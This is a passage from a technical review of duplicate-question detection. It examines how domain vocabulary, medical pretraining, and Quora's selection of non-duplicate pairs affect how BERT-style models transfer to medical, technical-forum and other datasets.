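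These instructions make shared words a poor guide to whether two questions match. One patient asks how many hours to wait after an antibiotic before drinking alcohol. Another took a last dose of azithromycin this morning and wants a few drinks at a party tonight. The questions match, but this is much easier to see if you know that azithromycin is an antibiotic. By contrast, "Is candida retested after treatment" and the same question about chlamydia differ by only one word but need different answers.

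The test set contains 836 pairs. No doctor wrote pairs for both the training and the test set, and no patient's question appears in both. A second doctor's judgements of the test pairs agreed with the intended labels 87.6% of the time.

McCreery and colleagues fine-tuned BERT twice, first on a large set of examples for an intermediate task and then on the roughly 2,200 medical pairs not set aside for testing. For comparison, they also fine-tuned BERT on the medical pairs alone. The table shows accuracy on the test pairs.

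| Intermediate task | Training examples | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 78.5% | 77.7% |
| Quora question pairs | 364,000 | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| HealthTap questions with answers | 364,000 | 81.6% | 82.6% |
| HealthTap questions with answers | full corpus of 1.6 million questions | 84.5% | not given |

Training on Quora made no measurable difference, even though the task was the same as in the final test. Training on the same number of examples from HealthTap's questions and answers raised accuracy by three to five points. HealthTap's advantage over Quora was 2.4 to 4.5 points, depending on how many medical pairs the team used in the second stage.

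The gain required a lot of data. BERT scored 78.3% with only about 27,000 examples from HealthTap's questions and answers, no better than when it skipped the intermediate task. It scored 79.2% with a similar number of examples from WebMD, a publisher of health information.

In the successful task, BERT judged whether an answer belonged to a question. The wrong answers came from other questions in the same category, such as acne or abdominal pain, so recognising the topic was not enough. The team made two other tasks from HealthTap's text. In one, BERT matched questions to their categories, and in the other it judged whether the beginning and end of an answer belonged together. BERT was less accurate on the medical pairs after training on either of these than with no intermediate task.

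All three tasks exposed BERT to medical words, so exposure alone cannot explain why only one task helped. Matching questions to categories may have taught BERT to ignore the differences between two questions about acne. The researchers suspect that the task of judging two halves of an answer didn't help because doctors word their answers differently from how patients word their questions.

They credit the successful task with teaching BERT medical knowledge. But that task differed from the Quora training in both its subject and what BERT had to do. Matching questions to answers might be good preparation even if the questions were about cooking or software. The team did not test this by training BERT on such pairs.

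### Rare terms, spelling and "coronavirus"

McCreery and colleagues report that unknown medical terms caused most errors by models without medical training, but they give examples rather than a count. In one matching pair, one patient mentions hypertension and the other high blood pressure. BERT missed the match with and without the Quora training, but recognised it after training on HealthTap's questions and answers.

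The researchers also edited some questions step by step to find out what had caused the models to fail. One patient asks whether coarctation of the aorta, a narrowing of the main artery, can cause poor growth. Another, who has the same condition and is 4 feet 8 inches tall, asks whether the two are related. Every version of BERT failed to recognise that these questions match. When the researchers changed the ending to "Could that be the reason I am 4'8"?", the version trained on questions and answers recognised the match. The version trained on Quora and the version with no intermediate task did so reliably only when the ending was "the reason I have not grown".

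The rare word "coarctation" probably did not cause the failures, because it appeared in both questions of every pair. A cross-encoder can match a term with itself piece by piece without having learned what it means. The ordinary language around the term seems to have caused the difficulty.

The team concluded in 2019 that training on questions and answers had taught BERT that 4 feet 8 inches is short, but the longer analysis in *Effective Transfer Learning for Identifying Similar Questions* makes this doubtful. The same version of BERT failed to match the questions when the team replaced the height with "so short", which should have been easier if the problem was knowing that the height was short. Its decisions evidently depended on phrasing as well as on medical facts.

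Spelling and capitalisation caused few errors in any of the models, although many of the patients' questions contain mistakes. The Fidelity researchers blame misspelt queries for some of their low scores, but they based this on the errors of their LSTM, not those of a model like BERT. The medical questions also have a median length of 20 tokens, so a misspelt word usually has plenty of context, whereas in a two-word search query it makes up half the text.

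Curai had a clearer vocabulary problem when it used its model to match customers' questions to published answers about COVID-19. The tokenizer's vocabulary contained neither "coronavirus" nor "COVID", and the model gave unexpected results. The engineers replaced both words with "disease", so that "How can I protect myself from COVID-19?" became "How can I protect myself from the disease?" The model still made mistakes, so they also required matched questions to share some important words.

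Replacing "COVID" with "disease" in both questions avoided two problems. BERT had to build "COVID" from pieces, and it had no information about the disease because its pretraining finished before the disease existed. The method is safe only when all the questions concern one disease. In a general medical service, it would make a question about flu identical to the same question about measles. The team had no labelled COVID-19 questions, so it could not measure how much the replacement helped.

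### Versions of BERT with medical pretraining

If unfamiliar words or missing medical knowledge were the main obstacle, pretraining on medical text should help, and several versions of BERT have had such pretraining. *BioBERT* (2019) continued BERT's pretraining on biomedical papers but kept BERT's vocabulary, partly to keep the two models compatible and partly because BERT can build new words from existing pieces. ClinicalBERT was made the same way with hospital notes, and BlueBERT with both kinds of text. *SciBERT* (Beltagy, Lo and Cohan, 2019) pretrained a model from scratch on 1.14 million scientific papers and gave it its own vocabulary, which shares only 42% of its tokens with BERT's.

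The first column of scores in the table comes from *Effective Transfer Learning for Identifying Similar Questions*, with no intermediate task. The other two come from *Identifying the Question Similarity of Regulatory Documents in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, a small 2023 study by Saraswat, Li and Jiang at the drug company Eli Lilly. They fine-tuned four models on Quora's pairs, either alone or together with about 8,600 pairs of clinical questions, and tested them on 150 pairs of questions about drug approvals and trials.

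| | Vocabulary | Medical pairs | Drug regulation, Quora training only | Drug regulation, Quora and clinical training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | BERT's | 78.5% | 82.0% | 90.7% |
| BioBERT | BERT's | 78.5% | 66.0% | 56.7% |
| ClinicalBERT | BERT's | 74.2% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| BlueBERT | BERT's | not tested | 82.0% | 84.7% |
| SciBERT | its own | 75.8% | not tested | not tested |

None of the specialised models beat BERT on the medical pairs. SciBERT scored almost three points lower than BERT, even though its tokenizer keeps "hypertension" and "nephropathy" whole and BERT's does not. The researchers suggest that scientific papers and hospital notes differ too much from the way patients write.

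ClinicalBERT came last on the medical pairs but did very well on the regulatory questions. Saraswat and colleagues think the regulatory questions are more like clinical notes than research papers. The two studies may also have used different models, since two teams each released a model called ClinicalBERT.

All four models in the regulatory test share BERT's vocabulary and so split words in nearly the same way, but their accuracy ranges from 57% to 91%, so their tokenizers cannot explain the range. BioBERT's low score may come from a failed training run rather than its pretraining, since it matched BERT on the medical pairs. Adding relevant clinical questions to its training made it worse, and the study reports only one result for each setting. With 150 test pairs, an accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about five points.

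BERT scored 82% after training only on Quora, so unfamiliar names need not prevent a good result. The test includes two questions about a trial called ELIANA, one on whether it is single-arm and the other on whether it is randomised. Both contain the same name and identification numbers, so deciding whether the questions match depends on the words "single" and "randomized".

Results are similar outside medicine. On PARADE's computer-science definitions, SciBERT's gain of 1.2 points over BERT is about 16 of 1,357 test pairs, which could be chance. He et al. also tested ALBERT-xxlarge, a larger model without specialised pretraining, which scored 75.3%, compared with 74.1% for SciBERT. But only 18% of SciBERT's papers are about computer science, so this was not a strong test of pretraining on the right subject.

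### Changing only the vocabulary

Comparisons between published models usually change both the vocabulary and the pretraining text. Gu and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by pretraining models on the same biomedical abstracts with two vocabularies, BERT's own and one built from the abstracts. They also compared hiding single word pieces during pretraining with hiding whole words. The table shows the average score on a benchmark of 13 biomedical datasets, on which BERT without biomedical pretraining scores 76.1.

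| | Hiding single pieces | Hiding whole words |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's vocabulary | 79.2 | 80.0 |
| Biomedical vocabulary | 79.6 | 81.2 |

Pretraining on biomedical text added at least three points even with BERT's vocabulary. The biomedical vocabulary added 0.5 points when pretraining masked single word pieces and 1.2 when it masked whole words. About three-quarters of the 1.2-point gain comes from one dataset with only 140 test questions.

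In another comparison, Gu and colleagues pretrained a model on general text and then on biomedical abstracts, using a biomedical vocabulary throughout. It averaged 80.0, slightly below the 80.3 of BioBERT, which uses BERT's vocabulary. The model with the biomedical vocabulary did better on 10 of the 13 datasets, by 0.1 to 1.6 points, but two small question-answering datasets lowered its average.

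Beltagy and colleagues found a similar effect. SciBERT scored 2.1 points higher than BERT across their scientific tasks, but only 0.6 points higher than a version pretrained on scientific text with BERT's vocabulary. They concluded that most of the benefit came from the scientific text. Both their comparison and the one in the table above are flawed because the models with BERT's vocabulary started from BERT's trained parameters, while those with a new vocabulary started from scratch.

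Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues avoided this by pretraining two models from scratch on the same text with different vocabularies. One model used PubMedBERT's tokenizer, and the other used a tokenizer they designed to split medical words more sensibly, for example by keeping "nephr", meaning kidney, in one piece. On a test of how well the splits match the meaningful parts of words, the new tokenizer scored 48.5 and PubMedBERT's scored 19.2. Yet the two models' scores differed by at most 0.7 points on five tests of finding disease, chemical and gene names in text. These tests favoured a better vocabulary because the task is to recognise the specialised terms themselves.

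### Medical embedding models

For embedding models, the kind of training matters much more than the vocabulary. Khodadad, Astaraki and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Domain Specification of Embedding Models in Medicine*, tested 17 models on 51 medical tasks, including 12 on judging pairs of texts. Some had only been through pretraining. Others had contrastive training, which moves the vectors of related texts closer together and those of unrelated texts further apart. For a text with vector z and its partner z⁺, the training software minimises

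loss = −log [ exp(cos(z, z⁺) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(z, zⱼ) / τ) ]

where the sum covers the partner and the other texts in the same batch, and τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between them. The loss is small when the partner is much closer to z than the other texts are.

The table compares four of the models by their average score across the four task types, on a scale from 0 to 1. BiomedBERT is a later name for PubMedBERT.

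| | Mainly general text | Medical text |
|---|---|---|
| Without contrastive training | BERT, 0.348 | BiomedBERT, 0.374 |
| With contrastive training | GTE Base, 0.518 | MedTE, 0.569 |

BiomedBERT has a biomedical vocabulary and was pretrained entirely on biomedical papers, but its F1 on judging question pairs was 0.64, compared with 0.69 for GTE Base, a general embedding model. Without fine-tuning, BERT also produces poor sentence embeddings on general text, and medical pretraining does not correct this, so the low score does not mean that BiomedBERT lacks medical knowledge.

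GTE Base and MedTE make a better comparison because they use the same tokenizer. Khodadad and colleagues made MedTE by training GTE Base on about two million medical pairs, such as a paper's title and the first sentence of its abstract. This raised its F1 on judging pairs to 0.74, so the model learned something useful about medical text without any new words in its vocabulary. The researchers removed the test examples from the training data, but some of the gain may still be specific to this benchmark because the training and test texts came from many of the same sources.

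Some questions still required knowledge that the embeddings lacked. In the tasks built from medical exams, a model had to recognise the correct answer among several options. Nearly every model had an F1 of 0.39, about the same as the 0.40 that a program would score by accepting every option if one in four were correct. MedTE scored slightly higher on one of the two exams, at 0.45.

### Adding words to newer models

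Models with larger vocabularies still split medical terms. *Evaluation of LLMs in Medical Text Summarization* (2025) found this in Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2, whose vocabularies have 128,000 and 151,000 entries. *Baichuan-M1* (2025) describes a medical language model whose developers consider a specialised vocabulary necessary for the best performance and combined a general tokenizer with a medical one.

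Balde, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Faster with Better Tokens*, measured how much adding new words to a model's vocabulary helps. They added 10,000 medical or legal tokens to Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, partly by replacing tokens that the models rarely or never used. Each new token's vector started as the average of the vectors for the pieces the model had previously split it into. They then continued pretraining on 100 million tokens of specialised text and compared the result with a model that had the same pretraining but no new tokens.

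The models summarised documents and were scored from 0 to 100 on how closely their wording matched a reference summary. On a random selection of medical cases, Llama-3.1 scored 23.0 before any adaptation, 24.9 after continued pretraining, and 25.0 when the new words were also added. Across all the medical tests, the new words changed the score by between −0.3 and +0.7 points. On legal documents, they lowered Qwen2.5's score by about 1.5 points. But another language model, acting as a judge, rated the medical summaries with new words as more coherent. The clearest benefit was faster training, with the models reaching their best results in 35% to 55% fewer steps.

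Vocabulary can matter much more when a small model learns from scratch. Warr, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Specialised or Generic?*, trained small models to summarise radiology reports. On chest X-rays, summaries from models with a tokenizer built from the reports scored 0.344 for overlap with the radiologist's own summary, while those from models with GPT-2's general tokenizer scored 0.214. Pretraining on biomedical abstracts greatly narrowed the gap on two other kinds of scan, but on X-rays the scores were still 0.359 and 0.220. However, these models had far less pretraining than BERT and had to write text as well as read it.

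### How much do words and knowledge each explain?

On the medical pairs, BERT without an intermediate task scored 9.1 points below the second doctor's rate of agreement. Training on 364,000 HealthTap examples closed about a third of that gap, and training on the full corpus closed about two-thirds. These shares are upper estimates of medical knowledge's contribution, because the training also involved connecting questions with answers. They are also approximate, since the agreement rate is not a strict ceiling and has a margin of error of about two points.

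No comparable estimate exists for unfamiliar words, because none of these studies changed only the vocabulary and then tested question matching. The closest evidence comes from other biomedical tasks, where a better vocabulary typically added about a point or less to a pretrained model's score. The effect could be larger on queries from Fidelity's customers, who type abbreviations such as "poa" with no context. Expanding the abbreviations with Fidelity's glossary and running RoBERTa again would show how much they affect the results.

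Unfamiliar words and missing domain knowledge need not explain all of the gap between 78.5% on medical pairs and 90% on Quora. A shortage of training pairs may explain much of it, since BERT had only about 2,200 medical pairs to learn from. With 1,000 to 5,000 Quora pairs, it scored only 78% to 82% on GLUE, although this comparison is rough because the share of duplicates differs. But adding 364,000 Quora pairs did not make up for the shortage, which suggests that much of what BERT learns from Quora's labels does not apply to the doctors' pairs.

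## Do models learn a rule for "same question" that other domains do not share?

Models trained on QQP learn shortcuts that fail on other data, such as labelling two questions as duplicates because they contain the same words. According to most of the evidence, these shortcuts come from how Quora chose the pairs for its dataset. The evidence that other organisations would label the same pairs differently is much weaker, because none of the experiments tested this directly.

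### How Quora chose its non-duplicates

Quora's original sampling method returned many more duplicates than non-duplicates, according to the copy of its release note on Baselight, so Quora added non-duplicates, including pairs of "related questions" on similar topics. It also warned that the dataset does not represent the questions people ask on the site.

The additions left a pattern unrelated to meaning. In *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) predicted QQP's labels from three counts that a program can make without analysing the questions' text. Two are how often each question in the pair appears in the dataset, and the third is how many other questions are paired with both. If the dataset pairs A with B, A with C and B with C, the third count for A and B is 1.

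On a test set in which half the pairs were duplicates, a classifier using only these counts was right 79.6% of the time, and one using only the third count was right 79.7% of the time. An LSTM given the text of the questions reached 82.6%, and a classifier using 15 measures of the wording, such as the share of common words, reached 68.2%. Two questions that both appear often tend to be duplicates, while a frequent question and a rare one tend not to be. Zhang, Bai and colleagues suspect that the added "related questions" appear in only a few pairs each, but they did not have Quora's sampling records to check.

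BERT does not receive these counts as input, so they matter only if a network can learn the pattern from the text. To test this, the researchers trained an LSTM on QQP and gave it 517,970 pairs, each a question and an exact copy of it. The network classified only 89.5% of these pairs as duplicates, and it gave lower scores to questions that appear just once in the dataset. However, all the questions came from the training data, so the network may have memorised individual questions, which it could not do with a bank's questions.

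The researchers then retrained the network with more weight on pairs whose labels the counts predict badly. When duplicates and non-duplicates are equally common, the weight is

w = 1 / P(label | counts)

so a duplicate to which the counts give only a 5% chance of being one has a weight of 20. The new version recognised 92.6% of the identical pairs. Its accuracy on MRPC, the collection of news sentences, rose from 51.9% to 56.8%, although a program that always answered "paraphrase" would have scored about 67%. When the researchers weighted the test pairs in the same way, the original network's accuracy on QQP fell from 84.0% to 78.8%. The pattern may therefore account for about five points of an LSTM's score. They did not repeat the test with BERT.

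### Shared words as a shortcut

Questions in QQP's duplicate pairs also share more words than those in its other pairs. The Jaccard index measures this overlap by dividing the number of distinct words that appear in both questions by the number that appear in either. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) report an average index of 0.51 for duplicates and 0.34 for other pairs in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*. A model can therefore classify many pairs correctly from word overlap alone.

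The shortcut fails when the same words in a different order mean something else, as in "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) found only about 1,000 pairs in QQP in which both questions contain exactly the same words, and 80% of those are duplicates. That leaves roughly 200 of QQP's 404,000 pairs from which a model can learn that word order can change the meaning.

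PAWS is a test made of such pairs. For the part based on Quora, the researchers worked as follows:

1. A program labels the words in a question by type, such as adjective or place name.
2. It moves words of the same type into each other's positions and uses a language model to find an order that reads naturally.
3. People correct or reject the results.
4. Five people judge whether the original and the new question mean the same, and the pair stays in the dataset only if at least four agree.

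This produced 12,665 pairs, of which 31% are duplicates. The researchers also made a larger set from Wikipedia sentences, adding paraphrases by translating sentences into German and back. The table shows accuracy on the Quora-based pairs before and after the researchers added 11,988 PAWS pairs to the training data.

| | QQP | PAWS, trained on QQP only | PAWS, trained on QQP and PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
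| Model of words and two-word sequences | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| LSTM | 86.3% | 34.8% | 57.6% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues found much the same drop in BERT's accuracy, from 91.3% on QQP to 32.2% on PAWS. The PAWS score is worse than random guessing and close to what a program would get by calling every pair a duplicate. Changing the threshold for calling a pair a duplicate would not have helped much. The area under BERT's precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds, was 35.1, while a random ranking would score about 31.

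The last column shows that BERT can use word order when the labels in its training data depend on it. Learning the PAWS labels did not reduce its accuracy on QQP, which stayed at 90.5%. The two sets of labels are therefore probably compatible, although BERT might have learned to recognise PAWS pairs and treat them separately.

Some of this new skill carries over to other text. Zhang, Baldridge and He tested a smaller network, DIIN, on the Wikipedia pairs. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 46.0 after training on QQP alone, 70.5 when they added the Quora-based PAWS pairs, and 92.9 when they added Wikipedia pairs instead.

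QQP contains some examples that contradict the shortcut. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues collected about 71,000 training pairs that a simple bag-of-words network either never got right or got right and later got wrong. In this group, the proportion of shared words is almost the same for duplicates (0.48) and non-duplicates (0.49). Fine-tuning BERT a second time on these pairs alone raised its accuracy on PAWS from 34.5% to 48.8%, without any PAWS training data, and lowered its accuracy on QQP from 90.9% to 89.0%. Its PAWS accuracy was still below the roughly 69% that always answering "not duplicate" would score.

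PAWS is deliberately difficult, and few real customers ask questions that are scrambled versions of each other. But a bank does need to know whether a customer is asking about moving money from savings to a pension or from a pension to savings. The shortcut may also help explain why training on Quora did not improve results on the medical pairs, which doctors wrote so that shared words would mislead.

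### From Quora to technical forums

PAWS keeps Quora's topics but changes the kind of pair. In *Adversarial Domain Adaptation for Duplicate Question Detection*, Shah, Lei and colleagues (2018) instead changed the websites the pairs came from. They trained an LSTM on Quora's pairs and tested it on four technical forums in the Stack Exchange network, including AskUbuntu, which is for users of the Ubuntu operating system. A fifth test used frequently asked questions from the phone company Sprint, with paraphrases written by annotators. For comparison, they ranked the same pairs with BM25, a standard keyword-matching score used in search engines.

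Forum users had marked some pairs as duplicates, and the researchers added 100 randomly chosen non-duplicates for each. They then measured how many duplicates each system found while making few false matches. As the threshold falls, a system flags more of the duplicates (the true positive rate, TPR) but also more of the non-duplicates (the false positive rate, f). Their measure, AUC(0.05), is the average true positive rate while the false positive rate rises from 0 to 5%:

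AUC(0.05) = (1 / 0.05) ∫₀^0.05 TPR(f) df

A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking, whose two rates are always equal, scores 0.025. The researchers chose this measure because users leave many duplicates unmarked, and an unmarked duplicate near the top of the ranking counts as an error. A few such errors lower AUC(0.05) only slightly, but they can badly distort a measure based on the position of the first correct match.

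The table shows results for the network trained on Quora. The last column gives the proportion of three-word sequences that Quora shares with each target site.

| Target | No adaptation | Adversarial adaptation | BM25 | Shared three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AskUbuntu | 0.446 | 0.446 | 0.644 | 0.326 |
| Android | 0.443 | 0.460 | 0.681 | 0.473 |
| Apple | 0.543 | 0.543 | 0.747 | 0.426 |
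| SuperUser | 0.624 | 0.649 | 0.765 | 0.338 |
| Sprint | 0.786 | 0.794 | 0.956 | 0.310 |

On AskUbuntu, the network found 45% of the duplicates on average over this range, compared with 64% for BM25, which matches keywords. The network did worse than BM25 on all five sites. The same design scored 0.828 when trained on AskUbuntu and tested on Apple's forum without adaptation, well above BM25's 0.747, so the network was not weak in general.

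Adversarial adaptation is meant to remove the differences between two sites from the network's representation of a question. A second network is trained to identify which site a question came from, while the first is trained both to match duplicates from the source site, such as Quora, and to make the second network fail. The method needs only unlabelled questions from the target site. It raised the score from 0.692 to 0.790 when the source was AskUbuntu and the target was the Android forum, but by at most 0.025 when the source was Quora.

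Shah and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between the effectiveness of adaptation and the proportion of three-word sequences that the source and target domains share. They do not define effectiveness, and the correlation depends heavily on the definition. They published both the overlap and the adapted score for nine source-target pairs. Across these pairs, overlap correlates at about 0.5 with the adapted score and at about 0.88 with its margin over BM25.

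Even a correlation of 0.94 would not show that unfamiliar wording causes the failures. The Stack Exchange forums have similar wording, but they also mark duplicates in the same way, and the researchers chose non-duplicates at random for all of them. Quora differs in all these respects. The pattern also disappears among the five Quora results, where Sprint shares the fewest three-word sequences with Quora and has the highest score, while Android shares the most and has nearly the lowest.

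### Two ways of using the same Quora labels

Yaghoobzadeh, Rochette and Hazen (2020), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Through Memorization*, repeated the AskUbuntu test with BERT. The model scored 0.515 when fine-tuned on about 9,100 of Quora's duplicates and accompanying non-duplicates, and 0.899 when fine-tuned on a similar number of AskUbuntu's own duplicates.

To separate the effect of unfamiliar text from the effect of the labels, they continued BERT's pretraining on unlabelled AskUbuntu questions. They then used each set of labels in two ways. The first was ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole network to predict the labels. The second, a nearest-neighbour method, left the adapted BERT unchanged. It represents each pair by the vector at the opening marker, finds the 100 labelled pairs with the most similar vectors, and calculates

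score = (sum of cosines to neighbours labelled "duplicate") / (sum of cosines to all 100 neighbours)

The table shows AUC(0.05) on AskUbuntu for labels from four sources. It also gives the average Jaccard index within each source's pairs and the Jaccard index between the source's whole vocabulary and AskUbuntu's.

| Source of labels | Word overlap, duplicates | Word overlap, non-duplicates | Vocabulary overlap with AskUbuntu | BERT, fine-tuned | Adapted BERT, fine-tuned | Adapted BERT, nearest neighbours |
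|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AskUbuntu | 0.16 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.899 | 0.923 | 0.936 |
| SuperUser | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.779 | 0.870 | 0.908 |
| Sprint | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.562 | 0.749 | 0.753 |
| Quora | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.515 | 0.609 | 0.800 |

Adapting BERT to AskUbuntu's text raised the Quora-trained classifier's score from 0.515 to 0.609, so unfamiliar text was part of the problem. Replacing the classifier with nearest neighbours then raised the score to 0.800. Both methods started from the same adapted BERT and used the same Quora labels, so unfamiliar text can't explain the second gain. The difference must lie in what the classifier learned from Quora's labels.

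The comparison with Sprint supports this. Sprint shares even less vocabulary with AskUbuntu than Quora does, yet a classifier trained on Sprint did better than one trained on Quora, both before and after the adaptation. In both Sprint and AskUbuntu, the non-duplicates are pairs drawn at random that share almost no words. Quora's non-duplicates are closely related questions that share more words on average than AskUbuntu's duplicates do.

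A classifier trained on Quora therefore learns to detect small differences between similar questions. As in Mussmann and colleagues' experiment, it gets little training in rejecting unrelated questions, which make up most of the AskUbuntu test. That explains how the Quora-trained network could lose to BM25. Shared words are a weak clue among Quora's pairs, but on AskUbuntu they separate most duplicates from random pairs, so counting them would have worked fairly well.

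Shah and colleagues appear to say they added random non-duplicates to Quora's training pairs too. But Yaghoobzadeh, Rochette and Hazen used the same data and measured an overlap of 0.30 for Quora's non-duplicates, which is much too high for random pairs.

Yaghoobzadeh, Rochette and Hazen conclude that Quora has a different "labeling function". A classifier trained on Quora does seem to learn a different rule from the one AskUbuntu requires. But their evidence concerns which pairs each dataset includes, not how people would label the same pair. If the two sites' labels seriously conflicted, the nearest-neighbour method should also have done badly, since it relies on Quora's labels too. It scored 0.800 with Quora's labels, which is closer to the 0.936 it reached with AskUbuntu's own labels than to the classifier's 0.609.

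Fine-tuning may also have damaged what BERT had learned from AskUbuntu's text, as seems to have happened to Gill and colleagues' model after six passes over Quora. But damage from fine-tuning in general would also have affected classifiers trained on the other sources' labels. Nearest neighbours beat the classifier by only 0.038 with SuperUser's labels and 0.004 with Sprint's, compared with 0.191 with Quora's. The classifier also had an advantage, because the researchers used a small set of labelled AskUbuntu pairs to decide when to stop training it.

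Differences in question length may explain some of what remains. AskUbuntu questions have a title and a longer, often rambling description, while most Quora questions are a single sentence.

### Models that seem to transfer well

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, found a much smaller drop in accuracy. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on QQP and tested them on TwitterPPDB, a set of paired tweets. BERT's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 87.6% and RoBERTa's from 91.1% to 86.7%, averaged over five training runs.

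The change in baseline makes this result less impressive. Lan, Qiu and colleagues (2017), in *A Continuously Growing Dataset of Sentential Paraphrases*, built the Twitter collection by pairing tweets that linked to the same web page and asking six people whether the tweets in each pair meant the same. In their test set, 19.5% of the pairs are paraphrases, so a program that always answers "no" is right about 80% of the time. If Desai and Durrett's test set has a similar share of paraphrases, BERT made about 37% fewer errors than that program. On QQP, it made about 74% fewer errors than a program that always answers "not duplicate". BERT's training on Quora was useful for tweets, but its advantage over these simple programs fell much more than its accuracy did.

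BERT's confidence also became less reliable. Desai and Durrett measured the average gap between how sure a model was and how often it was right. The gap rose from 2.7 points on QQP to 8.5 on Twitter for BERT, and from 2.3 to 9.6 for RoBERTa. A company that shows an answer only when the model is confident would be affected even if overall accuracy held up.

A more recent model seems to transfer almost perfectly to one specialised dataset. In *R-DEIM Net*, Pushp, Prajapati and Sarma (2026) trained a 76-million-parameter model on QQP, where it reached 90.1% accuracy, then tested it on seven other datasets without further training. It scored 98% F1 on Sprint's questions but only about 50% on MRPC and 54% on PAWS. The researchers describe the Sprint result as strong generalisation.

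The table compares the model's accuracy on each dataset with the accuracy of always giving the more common answer, which is calculated from the dataset's published label ratio.

| Dataset | Always the more common answer | Trained on QQP only | Fine-tuned on the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint (customer support) | 99.0% | 97.9% | 99.4% |
| SoDD (software questions) | 73.7% | 73.5% | 88.6% |
| MRPC (news) | 67.6% | 50.9% | 69.5% |
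| PIT (tweets) | 65.2% | 69.0% | 81.3% |
| SciTail (science statements) | 63.0% | 66.6% | 81.5% |
| PAWS (Wikipedia) | 55.8% | 53.5% | 68.8% |
| CQADupStack (Stack Exchange) | 50.0% | 52.3% | 80.3% |

The model trained only on QQP never beats the constant answer by more than four points, and on four of the seven datasets it does worse. Sprint's test set has 20,200 pairs, of which about 200 are duplicates. An accuracy of 97.9% means 424 errors. Even if the model had found all 200 duplicates, its positive-class F1 could be no higher than

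2 × 200 / (2 × 200 + 424) ≈ 0.49

The reported 98% must therefore be an average weighted by class size, in which non-duplicates count for 99% of the result. If so, the published accuracy and F1 imply that the model found only about 50 of the 200 duplicates and wrongly flagged about 275 other pairs as duplicates.

The same reconstruction suggests that the model labelled too few pairs of software questions as duplicates. On SoDD, the figures match a model that called only about 1% of pairs duplicates, although 26% are. On CQADupStack, it seems to have given the same answer to about 97% of pairs, most likely "not duplicate". A model trained on Quora's duplicates would be expected to do this, because they have about three times as much word overlap as AskUbuntu's. A different threshold might recover some of the lost accuracy, since fine-tuning on each dataset raised the scores to 88.6% on SoDD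 and 80.3% on CQADupStack. However, Pushp and colleagues did not report how well the model ranked the pairs.

The models' bias against the label "duplicate" may come partly from their training method, which counts a mistake on a non-duplicate twice as heavily as a mistake on a duplicate. The size of the effect in other models trained on QQP is therefore uncertain.

### Training without the non-duplicates

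If the non-duplicates are what makes QQP peculiar, a model that never sees them should transfer better. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *GAPX*. They point out that each paraphrase dataset gets its negative examples in its own way, and one of the datasets they used takes them from poor machine translations.

They trained two copies of BART, a pretrained model that can generate text, to write the second sentence of a pair when given the first. One copy learned only from duplicates and the other only from non-duplicates. To judge a new pair, s₁ and s₂, their system compares how probable each copy finds the second sentence:

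score = log P(s₂ | s₁, duplicate) − log P(s₂ | s₁, not duplicate)

The pair counts as a duplicate if the score is at least 0. The researchers replaced the second term with a constant to remove the influence of the non-duplicates.

They tested seven transfers between very different datasets, such as from QQP to the Wikipedia part of PAWS. The two copies together averaged 55.6% accuracy, and the copy trained only on duplicates averaged 71.3%. RoBERTa, trained in the usual way on both kinds of pair, averaged 58.4%. On the transfer from QQP to PAWS, RoBERTa scored 46.5% and the duplicates-only copy scored 69.3%.

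On QQP's own test pairs the order reversed, with 84.5% for RoBERTa and 73.2% for the duplicates-only model. Quora's non-duplicates therefore contain information that helps a model a great deal on Quora but hurts its performance elsewhere. The comparison is limited because the researchers used only 10,000 of QQP's training pairs, and because the duplicates-only model's results depend on the constant that sets how readily it labels a pair as duplicate. But the two versions of their system differ only in whether they use the non-duplicates, so the 16-point gain is good evidence that those pairs cause much of the poor performance elsewhere.

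### Answers of the wrong length

Models can pick up a dataset's conventions in tasks other than matching. Sengupta, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Answer This?*, studied models that answer a question by copying a passage from a document. They took versions of BERT and RoBERTa fine-tuned on SQuAD, a general dataset with short factual answers, and applied them unchanged to TechQA, a set of technical support questions.

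SQuAD's correct answers average 19 characters, and BERT and RoBERTa both gave answers of about 18 characters on it. TechQA's correct answers average 157 characters, because a support question often needs an explanation, but BERT's answers still averaged 18 characters and RoBERTa's 27. F1, which here measures how many words a model's answer shares with the correct one, fell from 88.3 on SQuAD to 6.4 on TechQA for BERT, and from 90.0 to 4.7 for RoBERTa.

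The length of BERT's answers barely changed, so it seems to have kept SQuAD's convention for what an answer looks like. An 18-character answer taken from inside a correct 157-character passage would have an F1 of about 21, so BERT must often have copied from the wrong place as well. An older network, BiDAF, scored 39.5, but its answers averaged more than 4,300 characters. Sengupta and colleagues caution against tying performance too closely to answer length.

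### Concept shift or a peculiarity of one dataset?

Concept shift, in which the same pair of questions should be labelled differently in another domain, would be the more serious problem for a company, because a model could not learn the company's own rule from any amount of Quora data. The experiments on PAWS and AskUbuntu mostly suggest that Quora's selection of pairs is the cause instead. BERT learned PAWS's labels without losing accuracy on Quora's, and Quora's labels worked fairly well on AskUbuntu when a method used them without retraining BERT. Either result would be unlikely if the labels seriously conflicted.

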